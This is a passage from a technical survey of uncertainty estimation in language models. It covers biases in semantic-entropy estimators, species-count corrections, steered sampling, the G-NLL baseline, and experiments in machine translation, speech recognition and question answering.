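The answers' probabilities also give a lower bound on the sequence entropy. Each answer contributes a term −p log p, and no term is negative, so the sum over the distinct answers seen so far cannot exceed the true entropy. In the bridge example, a sample containing every answer except "Peter Dahl" gives a lower bound of 1.09 nats, and the true entropy is 1.22 nats.

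### Is the semantic entropy estimate unbiased?

Full access to the model's probabilities only partly helps in estimating semantic entropy, because the model gives the probability of an answer but not of its meaning class. This causes a problem for the estimator that Kuhn and colleagues published and called unbiased.

Averaging −log p(class) over the sampled answers, using each class's exact probability, would give an unbiased estimate of the entropy. Common classes would count more because they are sampled more often. Kuhn and colleagues' formula instead counts each class once, and more sampling can make its estimate worse. Suppose the model in the Paris example also names a third city with probability one in a million. The true entropy hardly changes, but once that answer is sampled, the formula's average rises from 1.20 to 5.4 nats.

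Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, also reject the estimator, because they say nobody can sample directly from the distribution over meaning classes. That isn't quite right, since generating an answer and looking up its class does sample a class, but it doesn't give the class's exact probability. They estimate the class probabilities first, then compute the entropy from them, weighting each class by its probability, and report that this works better in practice than the original formula.

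OATML's *Nature* paper made a similar change, weighting each class by the rescaled total probability of its sampled answers. This estimate is also biased. It leaves out classes that were never sampled and gives too little weight to classes with many wordings. Suppose a model answers "London" half the time, always in the same words, and Paris the other half, spread evenly over a thousand wordings. Ten samples might contain "London" five times and five different sentences about Paris. The raw probabilities add up to 0.5 for London and 0.0025 for Paris, which after rescaling gives an entropy of 0.03 nats. The true entropy is 0.69 nats, which is also what counting the samples gives.

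Length normalisation, which the *Nature* paper uses, reduces this problem but introduces another. Suppose a model gives a one-token answer with probability 0.9 and a twenty-token answer with a different meaning with probability 0.1. The normalised scores are 0.90 and 0.89, so the estimated entropy is 0.69 nats instead of 0.33, however many samples one takes. With length normalisation, discrete semantic entropy therefore does not in general converge to the probability-based version as the number of samples grows, although the paper states that it does. In both examples, the discrete version gets closer to the true value, so it seems more useful than its common description as a fallback for closed models suggests.

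OATML's sampling also affects the estimate, because at each step it keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 0.9 and a maximum of 50 tokens. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.92 and "London" 0.08, this sampling never produces "London", so the entropy estimate is 0 instead of 0.28 nats even after a million samples. The OATML researchers say they did not find their method particularly sensitive to such details. That may well be true of its AUROC, but the estimated entropy is that of the truncated distribution rather than the model's full distribution.

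### What ten samples miss

Even without any trimming, a meaning with probability 0.05 is absent from ten samples 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ = 0.60). Ten samples can also contain at most ten meanings, so the discrete semantic entropy computed from them can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, even if the model spreads its probability over thousands of meanings.

Below the ceiling, the estimate is still too low on average. Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so chance variation in the observed shares lowers it more than it raises it. With ten equally likely meanings, the true entropy is 2.30 nats, but the entropy computed from ten samples averages 1.77 nats. For two meanings with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the same number of samples gives an average of 0.27 nats instead of 0.33. A common approximation for the bias is (K − 1)/(2N) nats for K meanings and N samples, so the bias shrinks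 fairly quickly as N grows if K is small.

A bias that affected every question equally would leave AUROC unchanged. This bias is largest for questions with many possible meanings, so it brings the highest estimates closer together but shouldn't often reverse the order of two questions. Chance variation is probably a bigger problem for ranking. The model with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 produces ten matching answers 35% of the time, and its estimated entropy is then exactly 0, the same as for a model that is certain. Ties are also common because ten answers can form only 42 combinations of group sizes, which limits discrete semantic entropy to at most 42 different values.

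### Estimating the number of unseen meanings

Ecologists face the same problem when they count species, because a short survey misses the rare ones. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) apply ecologists' methods to language models in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. The semantic alphabet size is the number of different meanings a model's answers to a question could have. If the frequencies of meanings follow Zipf's law, where the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on, ten samples can be expected to miss at least one meaning when there are more than four.

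The correction starts from the singletons, the meanings that appear exactly once. Many singletons suggest that more meanings remain unseen. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage is

C = 1 − f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of singletons and n the number of samples. Dividing the number of observed meanings by C estimates the alphabet size. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3, 1 and 1. There are two singletons, so C is 0.8 and the estimated alphabet size is 4/0.8 = 5.

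The Chao–Shen estimator uses the same coverage to correct the entropy. It multiplies each observed share by C, which reserves some probability for unseen meanings, and then divides each meaning's entropy term by the probability that the meaning appears in the sample at least once. In the example, this raises the entropy estimate from 1.17 to 1.45 nats.

McCabe and colleagues treat coverage as the fraction of all meanings that have appeared, but Good–Turing estimates the total probability of those meanings. The two agree if all meanings are equally likely. However, if a model assigns probability 0.9 to one meaning and 0.01 to each of ten others, a sample containing only the first covers 90% of the probability and about 9% of the meanings. The estimated alphabet size therefore tends to be too small when the missing meanings are rare.

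The Good–Turing formula also fails when all ten answers differ, because C is then zero. McCabe and colleagues' hybrid estimator therefore adds a second estimate of the alphabet size. This estimate is based on a network in which the answers are points linked by their entailment probabilities, and the network's eigenvalues provide a kind of fractional count of meanings. The hybrid uses the larger of the two estimates, or only the network estimate if all the answers differ.

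They tested the estimators on five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and POTATO is a small set of their own in which some questions have hundreds of acceptable answers. The table gives the range of mean squared errors across the five models, with ten samples per question.

| Dataset | Discrete semantic entropy | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
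|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.09–0.68 | 0.08–0.56 | 0.06–0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.18–1.43 | 0.15–0.91 | 0.12–0.75 |
| POTATO | 0.35–1.91 | 0.29–1.58 | 0.24–0.73 |
| BioASQ | 1.64–2.04 | 0.96–1.31 | 0.69–0.83 |

On BioASQ, the typical error (the square root of these figures) fell from about 1.3 or 1.4 to between 0.8 and 0.9, though an error of 0.8 is still larger than the entropy of a fair coin toss. The "true" value is also an estimate, the probability-based semantic entropy of 100 samples, which can miss rare meanings and undercount meanings that can be worded in many ways. The gains are large enough that the improvement is probably real, but the exact figures depend on this estimate.

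The corrected entropy also flagged wrong answers better than the other explicit estimates of semantic entropy. More surprisingly, two estimates of the alphabet size, including the hybrid one, ranked above nearly all the other methods that need no access to the model's internals. A count of meanings describes the model's distribution more crudely than entropy does, because it ignores how the probability is divided among the meanings, but it can evidently still be better at detecting errors.

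### Steering samples towards other meanings

Another method, SDLG, by Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, deliberately searches for rare meanings. It starts with one generated answer and looks for small changes that would alter its meaning. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "proposed" with "introduced" changes little, whereas replacing "Einstein" changes the claim.

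To find such tokens automatically, SDLG gives an inference classifier the answer paired with itself and computes how each token's internal representation would have to change for the classifier to output "contradiction". It then scores possible replacements by how much the original token matters to the meaning, how far the replacement would shift that meaning, and the probability the language model assigns to the replacement at that point. The language model then continues the answer from the highest-scoring replacements.

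Deliberately chosen answers are not a fair sample, so importance sampling weights each one by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the steered procedure. Suppose the model gives "London" a probability of 0.05 and "Paris" 0.95, and a steered procedure produces each half the time. Each "London" then has a weight of 0.1 and each "Paris" a weight of 1.9. Ten steered samples miss "London" only 0.1% of the time, and the standard error of its estimated probability is 0.016, compared with 0.07 for ten ordinary samples.

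However, the estimate for "Paris" gets worse, as its standard error rises from 0.07 to 0.30. Rescaling the two estimates to sum to 1 brings both standard errors to about 0.05, only a little better than the 0.07 of ordinary sampling. All this assumes that the steered procedure's probabilities are known and that it can produce every meaning that matters, since weighting cannot restore a meaning it never produces. The paper reports that SDLG beat existing methods on question answering while using the least computation.

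### Entropy against the most likely answer

Aichberger and colleagues, in the paper that proposed G-NLL, argue that the probability of the most likely answer is easier to estimate than entropy. Their theorem gives a sufficient number of samples for each. With ordinary sampling, the best of N sampled answers has a log-probability within ε of the maximum, with a failure chance of at most δ, if

N ≥ (1/P) ln(1/δ),

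where P is the total probability of all answers that are that close to the maximum. The plain entropy estimate is within ε of the truth if

N ≥ (b − a)² / (2ε²) × ln(2/δ),

where a and b are the lowest and highest log-probabilities of any answer. In a real model the range b − a can be enormous, because some strings are absurdly unlikely.

By the theorem, 5 samples are enough for the maximum and 891 for the entropy in the bridge example, with ε of 0.1 nats and a 5% failure chance. Fewer are actually needed, and the entropy bound is especially loose because it ignores how rarely the extreme answers occur. The maximum needs only 3 samples, while the entropy needs about 70 with the plain estimate and about 13 with the chain-rule estimate. With the chain-rule estimate, the entropy therefore needs about four times as many samples as the maximum, compared with nearly two hundred times as many under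 the theorem's bounds.

For some other distributions, entropy is much easier to estimate than the probability of the most likely answer. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of one in a million and spreads the rest evenly over a billion others. A single sample almost certainly gives the correct entropy, 20.7 nats, but a 95% chance of finding the most likely answer requires about three million samples. Aichberger and colleagues' argument is about typical language models, which they expect to concentrate probability on a few likely answers. The theorem also covers only the most likely of several random samples, so it doesn't guarantee anything about greedy decoding, which G-NLL uses.

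They therefore ran a simulation small enough to check exactly. The vocabulary had 20 tokens and every answer had four, so there were 160,000 possible answers. They generated 2,000 artificial models by drawing next-token probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to produce random sets of probabilities that sum to 1. The settings gave two tokens at each step an average probability of 0.42 each, and the other 18 about 0.15 in total.

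Greedy decoding came close to the true maximum in most of these models, as did beam search, which keeps several of the best partial answers at each step instead of one. The entropy estimates varied substantially even with multiple samples. In further tests with vocabularies of 20 and 100 tokens and answers of two to four tokens, greedy decoding found the most likely answer in every setting but one, where beam search found it by keeping two partial answers. The entropy estimates were noisier with larger vocabularies and longer answers.

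The comparison puts entropy at some disadvantage because the simulation used only the plain estimate. One plain sample has a standard deviation of about 2 nats and one chain-rule sample about 0.4, according to a rough calculation from the Dirichlet settings that assumes independent draws after each prefix. The chain-rule estimate would then have needed roughly a thirtieth as many samples.

The paper is inconsistent about sampling at a low temperature. The main text says that it increases the variance of the entropy estimate, but a figure caption in the appendix says that it lowers the variance and introduces bias. Either can happen, depending on whether the estimate uses importance weights. For a single choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the plain estimate has a standard deviation of 0.66 nats per sample. At a temperature of 0.5, with weights that correct for the sharper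 distribution, this rises to 2.06 nats, because the less likely token rarely appears but gets a large weight when it does. Without weights, the standard deviation falls to 0.24 nats, but the estimate converges to 0.13 nats instead of the true 0.33.

Random toy models also make greedy decoding look safer than it may be. When the probabilities after each prefix are drawn at random, the first token's probability is unrelated to the probabilities of what follows, so taking the most likely token is usually a good choice. In a real model the two can be related, as in the bridge example, where the more likely first name leads to two about equally likely surnames and the less likely one leads to a near-certain surname. The toy models are also very uncertain for such short answers. Their settings imply an average sequence entropy of about 4.9 nats, equivalent to roughly 140 equally likely answers,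 whereas a real model often puts most of its probability on one or two answers to a factual question. And since the artificial strings have no meanings and no right answers, even an accurate estimate of either quantity in the simulation could be useless for detecting mistakes.

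## Experiments in machine translation and speech recognition

Researchers used machine translation and speech recognition for early controlled tests of whether uncertainty scores can identify mistakes in real output. Models for both tasks generate text one token at a time, but a recording has essentially one correct transcript, while a sentence usually has many good translations. If variation in wording makes token entropy unreliable as an uncertainty score, the problem should be worse in translation.

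Malinin and Gales made this comparison in 2020, using specialised models rather than general-purpose language models. They trained ten models to translate English into German, ten to translate English into French, and six, trained on 960 hours of audiobooks, to transcribe speech. The models in each group had the same design and training data but different random seeds. Each group is called an ensemble, and averaging its models' next-token probabilities gives one combined distribution.

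For each input, Malinin and Gales computed the mean token entropy of the ensemble's best beam-search output and the average negative log-probability of its tokens. They present these as the chain-rule and plain estimates of sequence entropy. But a single output chosen by search isn't a random sample, so it makes more sense to treat the scores as two ways to score that output.

### The prediction rejection ratio

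AUROC requires each output to be either right or wrong, but most translations fall somewhere in between. Malinin and Gales therefore used the prediction rejection ratio, the same measure as in the tests of length correction. It compares how quickly the average error would fall if a person corrected the outputs one by one, starting with the most uncertain, with how quickly it would fall in a random order and in the best possible order. A random order scores 0% on average, the best order scores 100%, and a ranking that puts the better outputs first scores below 0%.

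If four transcripts have word error rates of 40%, 20%, 0% and 0%, their average is 15%. Correcting the worst one first lowers the average to 5%, and correcting the next lowers it to 0%. In a random order, the average is expected to fall by 3.75 points with each correction. If an uncertainty score ranks the 20% transcript first and the 40% one second, the average falls to 10% and then to 0%. Summed over the four corrections, the average is 17.5 points lower in the best order than in a random one, and 12.5 points lower in the score's order. The ratio is 12.5/17.5, or 71%.

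The table gives Malinin and Gales's results as percentages.

| Test set | Mean token entropy | Negative log-probability of the output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, English to German | 28.1 | 45.8 | 17.7 |
| News, English to French | 25.9 | 39.0 | 13.1 |
| Audiobooks, clean speech | 61.2 | 65.9 | 4.7 |
| Audiobooks, harder speech | 68.8 | 71.7 | 2.9 |
| Recorded meetings | 57.2 | 66.8 | 9.6 |

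### Why log-probability did better

Malinin and Gales attribute the gaps to entropy including the alternatives the model did not choose. Unlike token entropy, the negative log-probability depends on the chosen word, and it is low for a likely word and high for an unlikely one. Translation has more acceptable alternatives at each step than speech recognition, which adds more irrelevant entropy. The much smaller gaps for audiobooks fit this explanation.

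Meeting recordings also have one correct transcript, but the gap is twice as large for them as for clean speech. The speech models were trained only on audiobooks, and on meetings their word error rate was about 50% and their token probabilities were less concentrated. So the gap seems to depend on how widely the model spreads its probability, whether the spread comes from synonyms or from difficulty recognizing the words. The meetings don't test this cleanly, because the errors in their transcripts were also distributed differently, with few perfect transcripts.

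The advantage of log-probability is clearest when a model scores text that it didn't write. Dinh and Niehues (2025), in the preprint of *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, had two translation models score English-to-German translations from other systems, in which people had marked each wrong word. They measured error detection with the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The two models reached 0.110 and 0.138 with the probability of each word, but −0.005 and 0.001 with token entropy. This is expected, because the entropy at a position doesn't depend on which word the other system put there.

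Both scores did worse in translation than in speech recognition, probably partly because of how Malinin and Gales graded the translations. They used BLEU, which measures overlap with the words and phrases of a reference translation. BLEU gives a good paraphrase a low grade, so a model that is rightly confident in one appears to be confidently wrong. They acknowledge this and say that human ratings would be a better but more expensive test.

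### Confident copying

Malinin and Gales also tested how well uncertainty scores could detect unfamiliar input, measured by AUROC, where 50% is chance. For the speech models, mean token entropy had an AUROC of 97.5% for separating clean audiobook speech from meetings, and 99.9% for separating it from French speech. For the English-to-German models, its AUROC was 82.2% for separating normal English sentences from ones with shuffled words.

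The same score failed badly when the English-to-German models received French sentences. The AUROC was 26.4%, so a French sentence got a higher uncertainty score than an English one only about a quarter of the time. For German sentences, the AUROC was 39.8%. The models were copying the input into the output with high confidence. Negative log-probability did even worse, at 18.5% for French and 28.7% for German, so this failure isn't specific to entropy.

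What did help was measuring how much the members of the ensemble disagreed. Malinin and Gales introduced a measure called reverse mutual information, which is

average over models of E[log p(output | ensemble) − log p(output | model)],

where E is the average over outputs from the ensemble. It is zero if all the models give the same probabilities, however uncertain they are.

Suppose two models each give a probability of 0.5 to each of two synonyms. The entropy of their combined distribution is 0.69 nats, but their disagreement is 0. Now suppose one model gives a probability of 0.99 to copying a foreign word, the other gives 0.90, and both give the rest to the same alternative. The entropy falls to 0.21 nats, but the disagreement rises to 0.03 nats. Entropy therefore ranks the choice between synonyms as more uncertain, and disagreement reverses that order.

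With five beam-search outputs per sentence, reverse mutual information, which measures disagreement among the models in an ensemble, detected French input with an AUROC of 79.6% and German input with 89.2%. Token entropy computed from the same outputs scored 27.1% and 40.8%. But reverse mutual information was worse than negative log-probability at finding bad translations of ordinary English, with a prediction rejection ratio of 28.9% compared with 45.8% for English to German. Disagreement can miss these errors because all the models in an ensemble can mistranslate a familiar sentence in the same way.

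Ensembles are rarely available for large language models. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, point to the storage and computation needed to keep several versions of a model's weights and run each one. Drawing more answers from one model isn't a substitute, because a model that copies its input with near certainty will produce the same copy almost every time.

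### Similarity-sensitive entropy in translation

Cheng and Vlachos (EACL 2024) tested whether entropy works better in translation when it accounts for similarity in meaning. They used English to German, Estonian to English and Nepali to English, which have large, medium and small amounts of training data respectively. For each sentence, they generated one translation with beam search and drew 128 random samples, excluding tokens with a probability below 0.02. They measured similarity by comparing sentence vectors, both with and without the tuned power described earlier.

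CometKiwi, a model trained on human ratings, scored the beam-search translations without reference translations. The table shows the rank correlation between each uncertainty score and translation quality, with the sign set so that higher is better.

| Score | English–German | Estonian–English | Nepali–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy, one translation | 0.244 | 0.248 | 0.242 |
| Negative log-probability per token, one translation | 0.352 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
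| Mean token entropy, 128 samples | 0.265 | 0.535 | 0.545 |
| Negative log-probability per token, 128 samples | 0.315 | 0.539 | 0.530 |
| Sequence entropy, 128 samples | 0.371 | 0.369 | 0.567 |
| Similarity-sensitive entropy, untuned | 0.304 | 0.543 | 0.562 |
| Similarity-sensitive entropy, tuned | 0.487 | 0.655 | 0.676 |

Negative log-probability again did better than token entropy for a single translation, in a comparison that did not use BLEU. Averaging over 128 samples almost removed the difference for the two language pairs that translate into English. This supports Malinin and Gales's explanation that log-probability has an advantage because it describes the particular words in the output. An average over many samples no longer describes any particular output.

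Tuned similarity-sensitive entropy was the best score for every language pair, with a lead of 0.11 to 0.12 over the best score that ignored similarity. Without tuning, it did worse than ordinary sequence entropy on English to German. The gain therefore depends on having some translations with quality ratings to tune on, which the simpler scores don't need.

Cheng and Vlachos also tested the idea against human ratings, using translations from other systems. They scored each translation by how little it resembled their own model's samples. The scores' correlation with the ratings was 0.720 for Estonian and 0.648 for Nepali, well above 0.574 and 0.325 for negative log-probability per token. For English to German it was 0.436, barely better than 0.421 for total negative log-probability. CometKiwi, which was trained on human ratings, had correlations between 0.623 and 0.859.

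The right measure of similarity depends on what the translation is for. In another experiment, Cheng and Vlachos tried to predict how many of the names in the reference would appear in the translation. Sequence entropy had a correlation of 0.006 for Estonian and 0.158 for Nepali. Similarity-sensitive entropy with sentence vectors did somewhat better, at 0.239 and 0.256. When they instead defined similarity as the proportion of name tokens that two translations share, the correlations rose to 0.500 and 0.467.

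### Work with newer models

The LM-Polygraph benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues covered French-to-English and German-to-English translation with two general-purpose language models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. The best uncertainty score depended on the metric used to grade the translations. With the learned metric COMET, no method was clearly best, and simple scores based on token probabilities did best for Mistral. With AlignScore, which checks whether one text supports another, methods that compare sampled translations using an inference classifier were clearly best. AlignScore may favour these methods because it evaluates translations in a similar way.

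In the published version of their 2025 paper, Dinh and Niehues improved on the original comparison between speech recognition and translation by using one model, OpenAI's Whisper, both to transcribe recordings and to translate them into English. When Whisper transcribed, most of the tokens it chose had a probability close to 1. When it translated, the probabilities were much more spread out, and human annotators confirmed that there was usually more than one valid next token. After "Some animals", for example, Whisper divided most of its probability between a comma, "like" and "such as", all reasonable continuations.

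The proposed remedy, BoostedProb, looks for a sharp drop in the sorted token probabilities and treats every token above the drop as a likely valid choice. If the chosen token is in this group, its score is the group's total probability. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25, and the rest is spread thinly over the vocabulary. Any of the three then scores 0.90. Averaged over several tasks, BoostedProb's correlation with quality was 0.194 higher than that of raw probability. However, it can give high scores to nonsense when the model is confident. In an example from the preprint, a small version of Whisper translated a Chinese sentence about trains and cars as "There we have it", and at one step the group of likely tokens consisted of "are", "have" and "go".

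The preprint also contains a result that seems to favour entropy. In speech translation with Whisper, mean token entropy correlated with quality at 0.295 to 0.402, and sequence probability at only 0.053 to 0.213. But Dinh and Niehues used the raw product of the token probabilities, without taking logs or adjusting for length, so long translations all score close to zero. This makes sequence probability a weak baseline in a test of linear correlation. Even so, entropy did worse than this baseline in three of the four text-translation tests in the same table.

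Softmax probabilities must sum to 1, so "begin" and "start" can't both score close to 1 after "I will", even if both give perfect translations. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (Dinh and Niehues, 2026) adds a second output layer that gives each token its own score between 0 and 1, so that both can score high. The layer is trained to give high scores to the tokens in the training text and low scores to a sample of other tokens. The sample leaves out tokens to which the original model gives a high probability, since these may be valid alternatives.

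The English-to-German translation tests used Tower, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, and OLMo, a general model with 1 billion. Sequence entropy estimated from ten samples had a correlation of only 0.093 with translation quality for Tower and 0.106 for OLMo. Computing the entropy from the new layer's scores instead raised the correlations to 0.441 and 0.552. Ten samples were evidently enough for a useful signal, so sampling error can't be the main reason ordinary entropy did so badly. A likely cause is that probability is split between valid wordings, though length may also play a part, because a token with a score near 1 adds almost nothing to the total. The new layer's score for a single translation had even higher correlations, 0.468 and 0.606, and required no sampling.

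The new layer also worked well on biomedical translations rated by people. Averaged over seven language pairs, Tower's correlation with the ratings was 0.325 with the new layer and 0.098 with ordinary probability. CometKiwi reached only 0.197, although it was well ahead on the general translations that resembled its training data.

Another approach is to train the translation model so that its probabilities match quality more closely. Wu and Monz (2025) entered a model trained this way in a competition for judging translations, described in *UvA-MT at WMT25 Evaluation Task*. They concluded that a language model's confidence can be a strong signal of quality, particularly where human ratings are lacking. But their model scored its own translations disproportionately high, which is a serious problem when comparing it with other systems.

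## Experiments in question answering and tool use

Factual questions are easier to grade than translations because most have a single right answer, even if it can be phrased in many ways. This makes them a natural test for semantic entropy, and researchers have used them in many comparisons of uncertainty scores since 2023.

### Early results for semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues ran their tests on models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters from OPT, an open family that Meta released in 2022. They took about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, where the model answers from memory, and CoQA, where it can consult a passage. The model wrote ten answers per question, and an answer counted as right if it overlapped enough with the reference answer.

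With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, higher than sequence entropy with or without length normalisation. It also did much better than P(True), which shows the model several of its own answers, asks whether a particular one is true, and measures the probability it assigns to "True". The gap between semantic entropy and length-normalised entropy widened with more samples.

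Length normalisation had a large effect on CoQA and none on TriviaQA. Reference answers in TriviaQA are nearly all single words or very short phrases, while those in CoQA vary in length. Dividing by length can't change the ranking much if every answer has about the same number of tokens.

Counting the different meanings among the ten answers worked almost as well on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.79. The model gave an average of 3.89 meanings when it was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. On CoQA the averages were only 1.77 and 1.27, and the AUROC was 0.66.

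Kuhn and colleagues also found that a sampling temperature of 0.5 gave the best AUROC for both semantic entropy and length-normalised entropy. Earlier work had used 1.0, which they think made sequence entropy look weaker than it is. Sampling at 0.5 estimates the entropy of the model's original distribution poorly, but it evidently helps find errors.

In 2024, OATML's *Nature* paper reported a larger test of six models on five datasets. The models came from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The datasets covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, questions from Google searches and arithmetic word problems. The models answered in full sentences without supporting passages, and their answers averaged 96 characters.

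Across the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for length-normalised entropy, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal representations. The classifier got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes.

One of OATML's examples shows why semantic entropy does better. When asked which sector of construction refineries belong to, a Llama 2 model named the industrial sector in all its answers, but in different words. Length-normalised entropy therefore flagged the answer as a likely confabulation, while semantic entropy did not.

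A lead of 0.10 over 30 combinations is strong evidence that semantic entropy beats length-normalised entropy on answers of this kind. But length-normalised entropy should do worst on full sentences, because variation in wording and dilution both affect it there. The main comparison doesn't show whether semantic entropy also beats simpler scores that avoid one of these problems.

### The missing baseline

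In the 2026 version of the paper that proposed G-NLL, Aichberger and colleagues criticize most earlier studies for omitting an obvious baseline, the probability of the model's most likely answer. Some studies, including those by Kuhn and colleagues and by OATML, did not include such a score among their main baselines. Others divided it by the answer's length or didn't specify how they generated the answer.

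The LM-Polygraph project was an exception. Its software has included the probability of the whole answer as a baseline since 2023. Vashurin and colleagues used the software for their benchmark, where simple probability scores had mixed results in translation.

The omission matters because G-NLL requires almost no extra computation. A system that answers with greedy decoding has already computed the probability of every token it chose. Semantic entropy with ten extra samples requires roughly ten times the computation of a single answer, plus a step to compare the samples.

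Aichberger and colleagues also justified the score theoretically, using the penalties for probabilistic predictions described earlier. A penalty is called a proper scoring rule if nobody can lower their expected penalty by reporting probabilities other than the true ones. The logarithmic penalty, which leads to sequence entropy, is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities minimize the expected penalty. The zero-one penalty, which leads to maximum sequence probability, is proper but not strictly. It depends only on which answer a prediction ranks first, so two predictions that rank "Peter Lund" first get the same penalty even if one gives him a probability of 0.36 and the other 0.99.

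The full derivation also considers other models that could have resulted from the same training data. The expected penalty then splits into two terms, one for the spread of the given model's own answers and one for how much the alternative models' answers differ from them. The second term is very hard to estimate for models with billions of parameters, so Aichberger and colleagues drop it, as most work on entropy does.

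Maximum sequence probability is also closely related to entropy. The Rényi entropy of order α is

H_α = log(Σ p(answer)^α) / (1 − α),

where the sum runs over all complete answers. As α approaches 1, this becomes ordinary sequence entropy. As α grows, the most likely answers count for more, and in the limit only the top answer matters. The limit is −log of the maximum sequence probability, which is called the min-entropy. In the bridge example, the Rényi entropy is 1.22 nats for α near 1, 1.16 for α = 2, and 1.02 in the limit. G-NLL, at 1.11 nats, is an approximation to this last value.

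The top answer's probability matters most, at least in an idealised case where each meaning has only one wording and the model's probabilities match how often its answers are right. The top answer's chance of being wrong is then 1 minus its probability, so no other score computed from the model's distribution can be expected to rank the questions better.

Even in this ideal case, entropy can rank questions in the wrong order. Suppose that on one question a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.6 and a single alternative 0.4, so the entropy is 0.67 nats. On a second question, it gives its top answer 0.7 and thirty alternatives 0.01 each, so the entropy is 1.63 nats. The second question has higher entropy, but its top answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, compared with 40% for the first.

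An answer can be worded in many ways, so the probability of the most likely meaning class would be a better measure. Aichberger and colleagues define this quantity but leave testing it to future work, because estimating it requires several samples and so loses the computational advantage.

### How G-NLL compares

Aichberger and colleagues tested six models: the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B. The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (arithmetic problems). Each model answered once in short phrases and once in full sentences. The short answers were graded by word overlap and again by a language model, and the full-sentence answers only by the language model. Six models with three combinations of answer format and grading method give 18 settings, and the results for each are averaged over the three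 datasets.

The entropy scores used ten samples, at a temperature chosen on separate questions. The table gives the mean AUROC over the six models.

| Answers and marking | G-NLL | Discrete semantic entropy | Semantic entropy | Sequence entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases, word overlap | 0.826 | 0.807 | 0.795 | 0.779 |
| Short phrases, model as judge | 0.719 | 0.709 | 0.701 | 0.690 |
| Full sentences, model as judge | 0.617 | 0.606 | 0.574 | 0.562 |
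| All 18 settings | 0.721 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.677 |

G-NLL had the highest AUROC in 13 of the 18 settings. It led in ten of the twelve settings with short answers but only three of the six with full sentences. It did worst with the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama, where it came first in none of the three settings. When that model answered in full sentences, G-NLL's AUROC was 0.562, against 0.600 for discrete semantic entropy. This is a concern because most people use large instruction-tuned models, and the study tested only one.

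All the methods were weak on full sentences, with a highest AUROC of 0.649 across those six settings. OATML reported 0.790 for semantic entropy on sentences, with older models and a partly different set of questions. Aichberger and colleagues followed OATML's method of generating answers, so the models, datasets and marking are the most likely reasons for the gap, but the two papers don't show which matters most.

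In practice, the choice of score changes accuracy by only about one percentage point. If a system withholds the 20% of answers with the highest uncertainty, the average accuracy of the rest is 72.9% with G-NLL, 72.0% with length-normalised entropy and 71.8% with discrete semantic entropy. The main advantage of G-NLL is that it requires generating only one answer.

The comparison tuned the sampling methods' temperature, which was fair to them, but it was less fair in using the plain estimate of sequence entropy. That estimate is often noisier than the chain-rule estimate, so sampling noise may account for some of sequence entropy's poor results.

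A further test on TriviaQA supports the theory behind G-NLL. Aichberger and colleagues generated a single answer in different ways and used its negative log-probability as the score. Greedy answers worked much better than randomly sampled ones, and beam search, which usually finds a slightly more probable answer, worked slightly better still. When they repeated the main comparison on beam-search answers, G-NLL's lead over discrete semantic entropy shrank from 0.014 to 0.009.

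G-NLL requires the probabilities of the chosen tokens, which discrete semantic entropy doesn't need. Aichberger and colleagues expect modern interfaces to provide these probabilities, but a 2026 study of tool use, which Aichberger also worked on, notes that the leading models tend not to.

### Why a score over strings can work

G-NLL performs well even though it ignores meaning. If a model splits its probability evenly between "TV" and "television", the split adds 0.69 nats to the model's G-NLL score, even though both words mean the same thing.

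Part of the explanation is that short phrases can be worded in fewer ways. Greedy decoding also reduces how much wording adds to the score. Suppose a sentence has five places where the model chooses between two synonyms with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. These choices add 2.50 nats to the sequence entropy but only 1.12 nats to G-NLL, which counts the more likely word each time. If the model instead spreads its probability evenly over ten possible names, both scores rise by 2.30 nats. G-NLL therefore gives lopsided choices less weight than entropy does, but gives even choices the same weight. This helps if wording choices tend to be more lopsided than guesses about facts, which seems plausible, but these experiments don't test it.

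Summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them also matters. When Aichberger and colleagues divided G-NLL by length, its mean AUROC on full sentences fell from 0.617 to 0.547, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. They attribute the drop to dilution. Studies that tested only a length-normalised score for a single answer will have made single-answer scores look much worse than they can be.

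G-NLL has no sampling noise, and it describes the answer the user sees. Semantic entropy describes the spread of all the model's answers, so it gives the same value whether the greedy answer belongs to the largest meaning class or a small one. Log-probability had a similar advantage over token entropy in translation.

G-NLL may also do well because it rises with answer length, and a long answer to a trivia question may be more likely to be wrong, or at least more likely to fail a test of word overlap. On short answers, G-NLL led discrete semantic entropy by 0.019 with word-overlap marking and by 0.010 with the judge, so the marking method may explain some of the lead but probably not all of it.

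### Near-zero token entropy in small models

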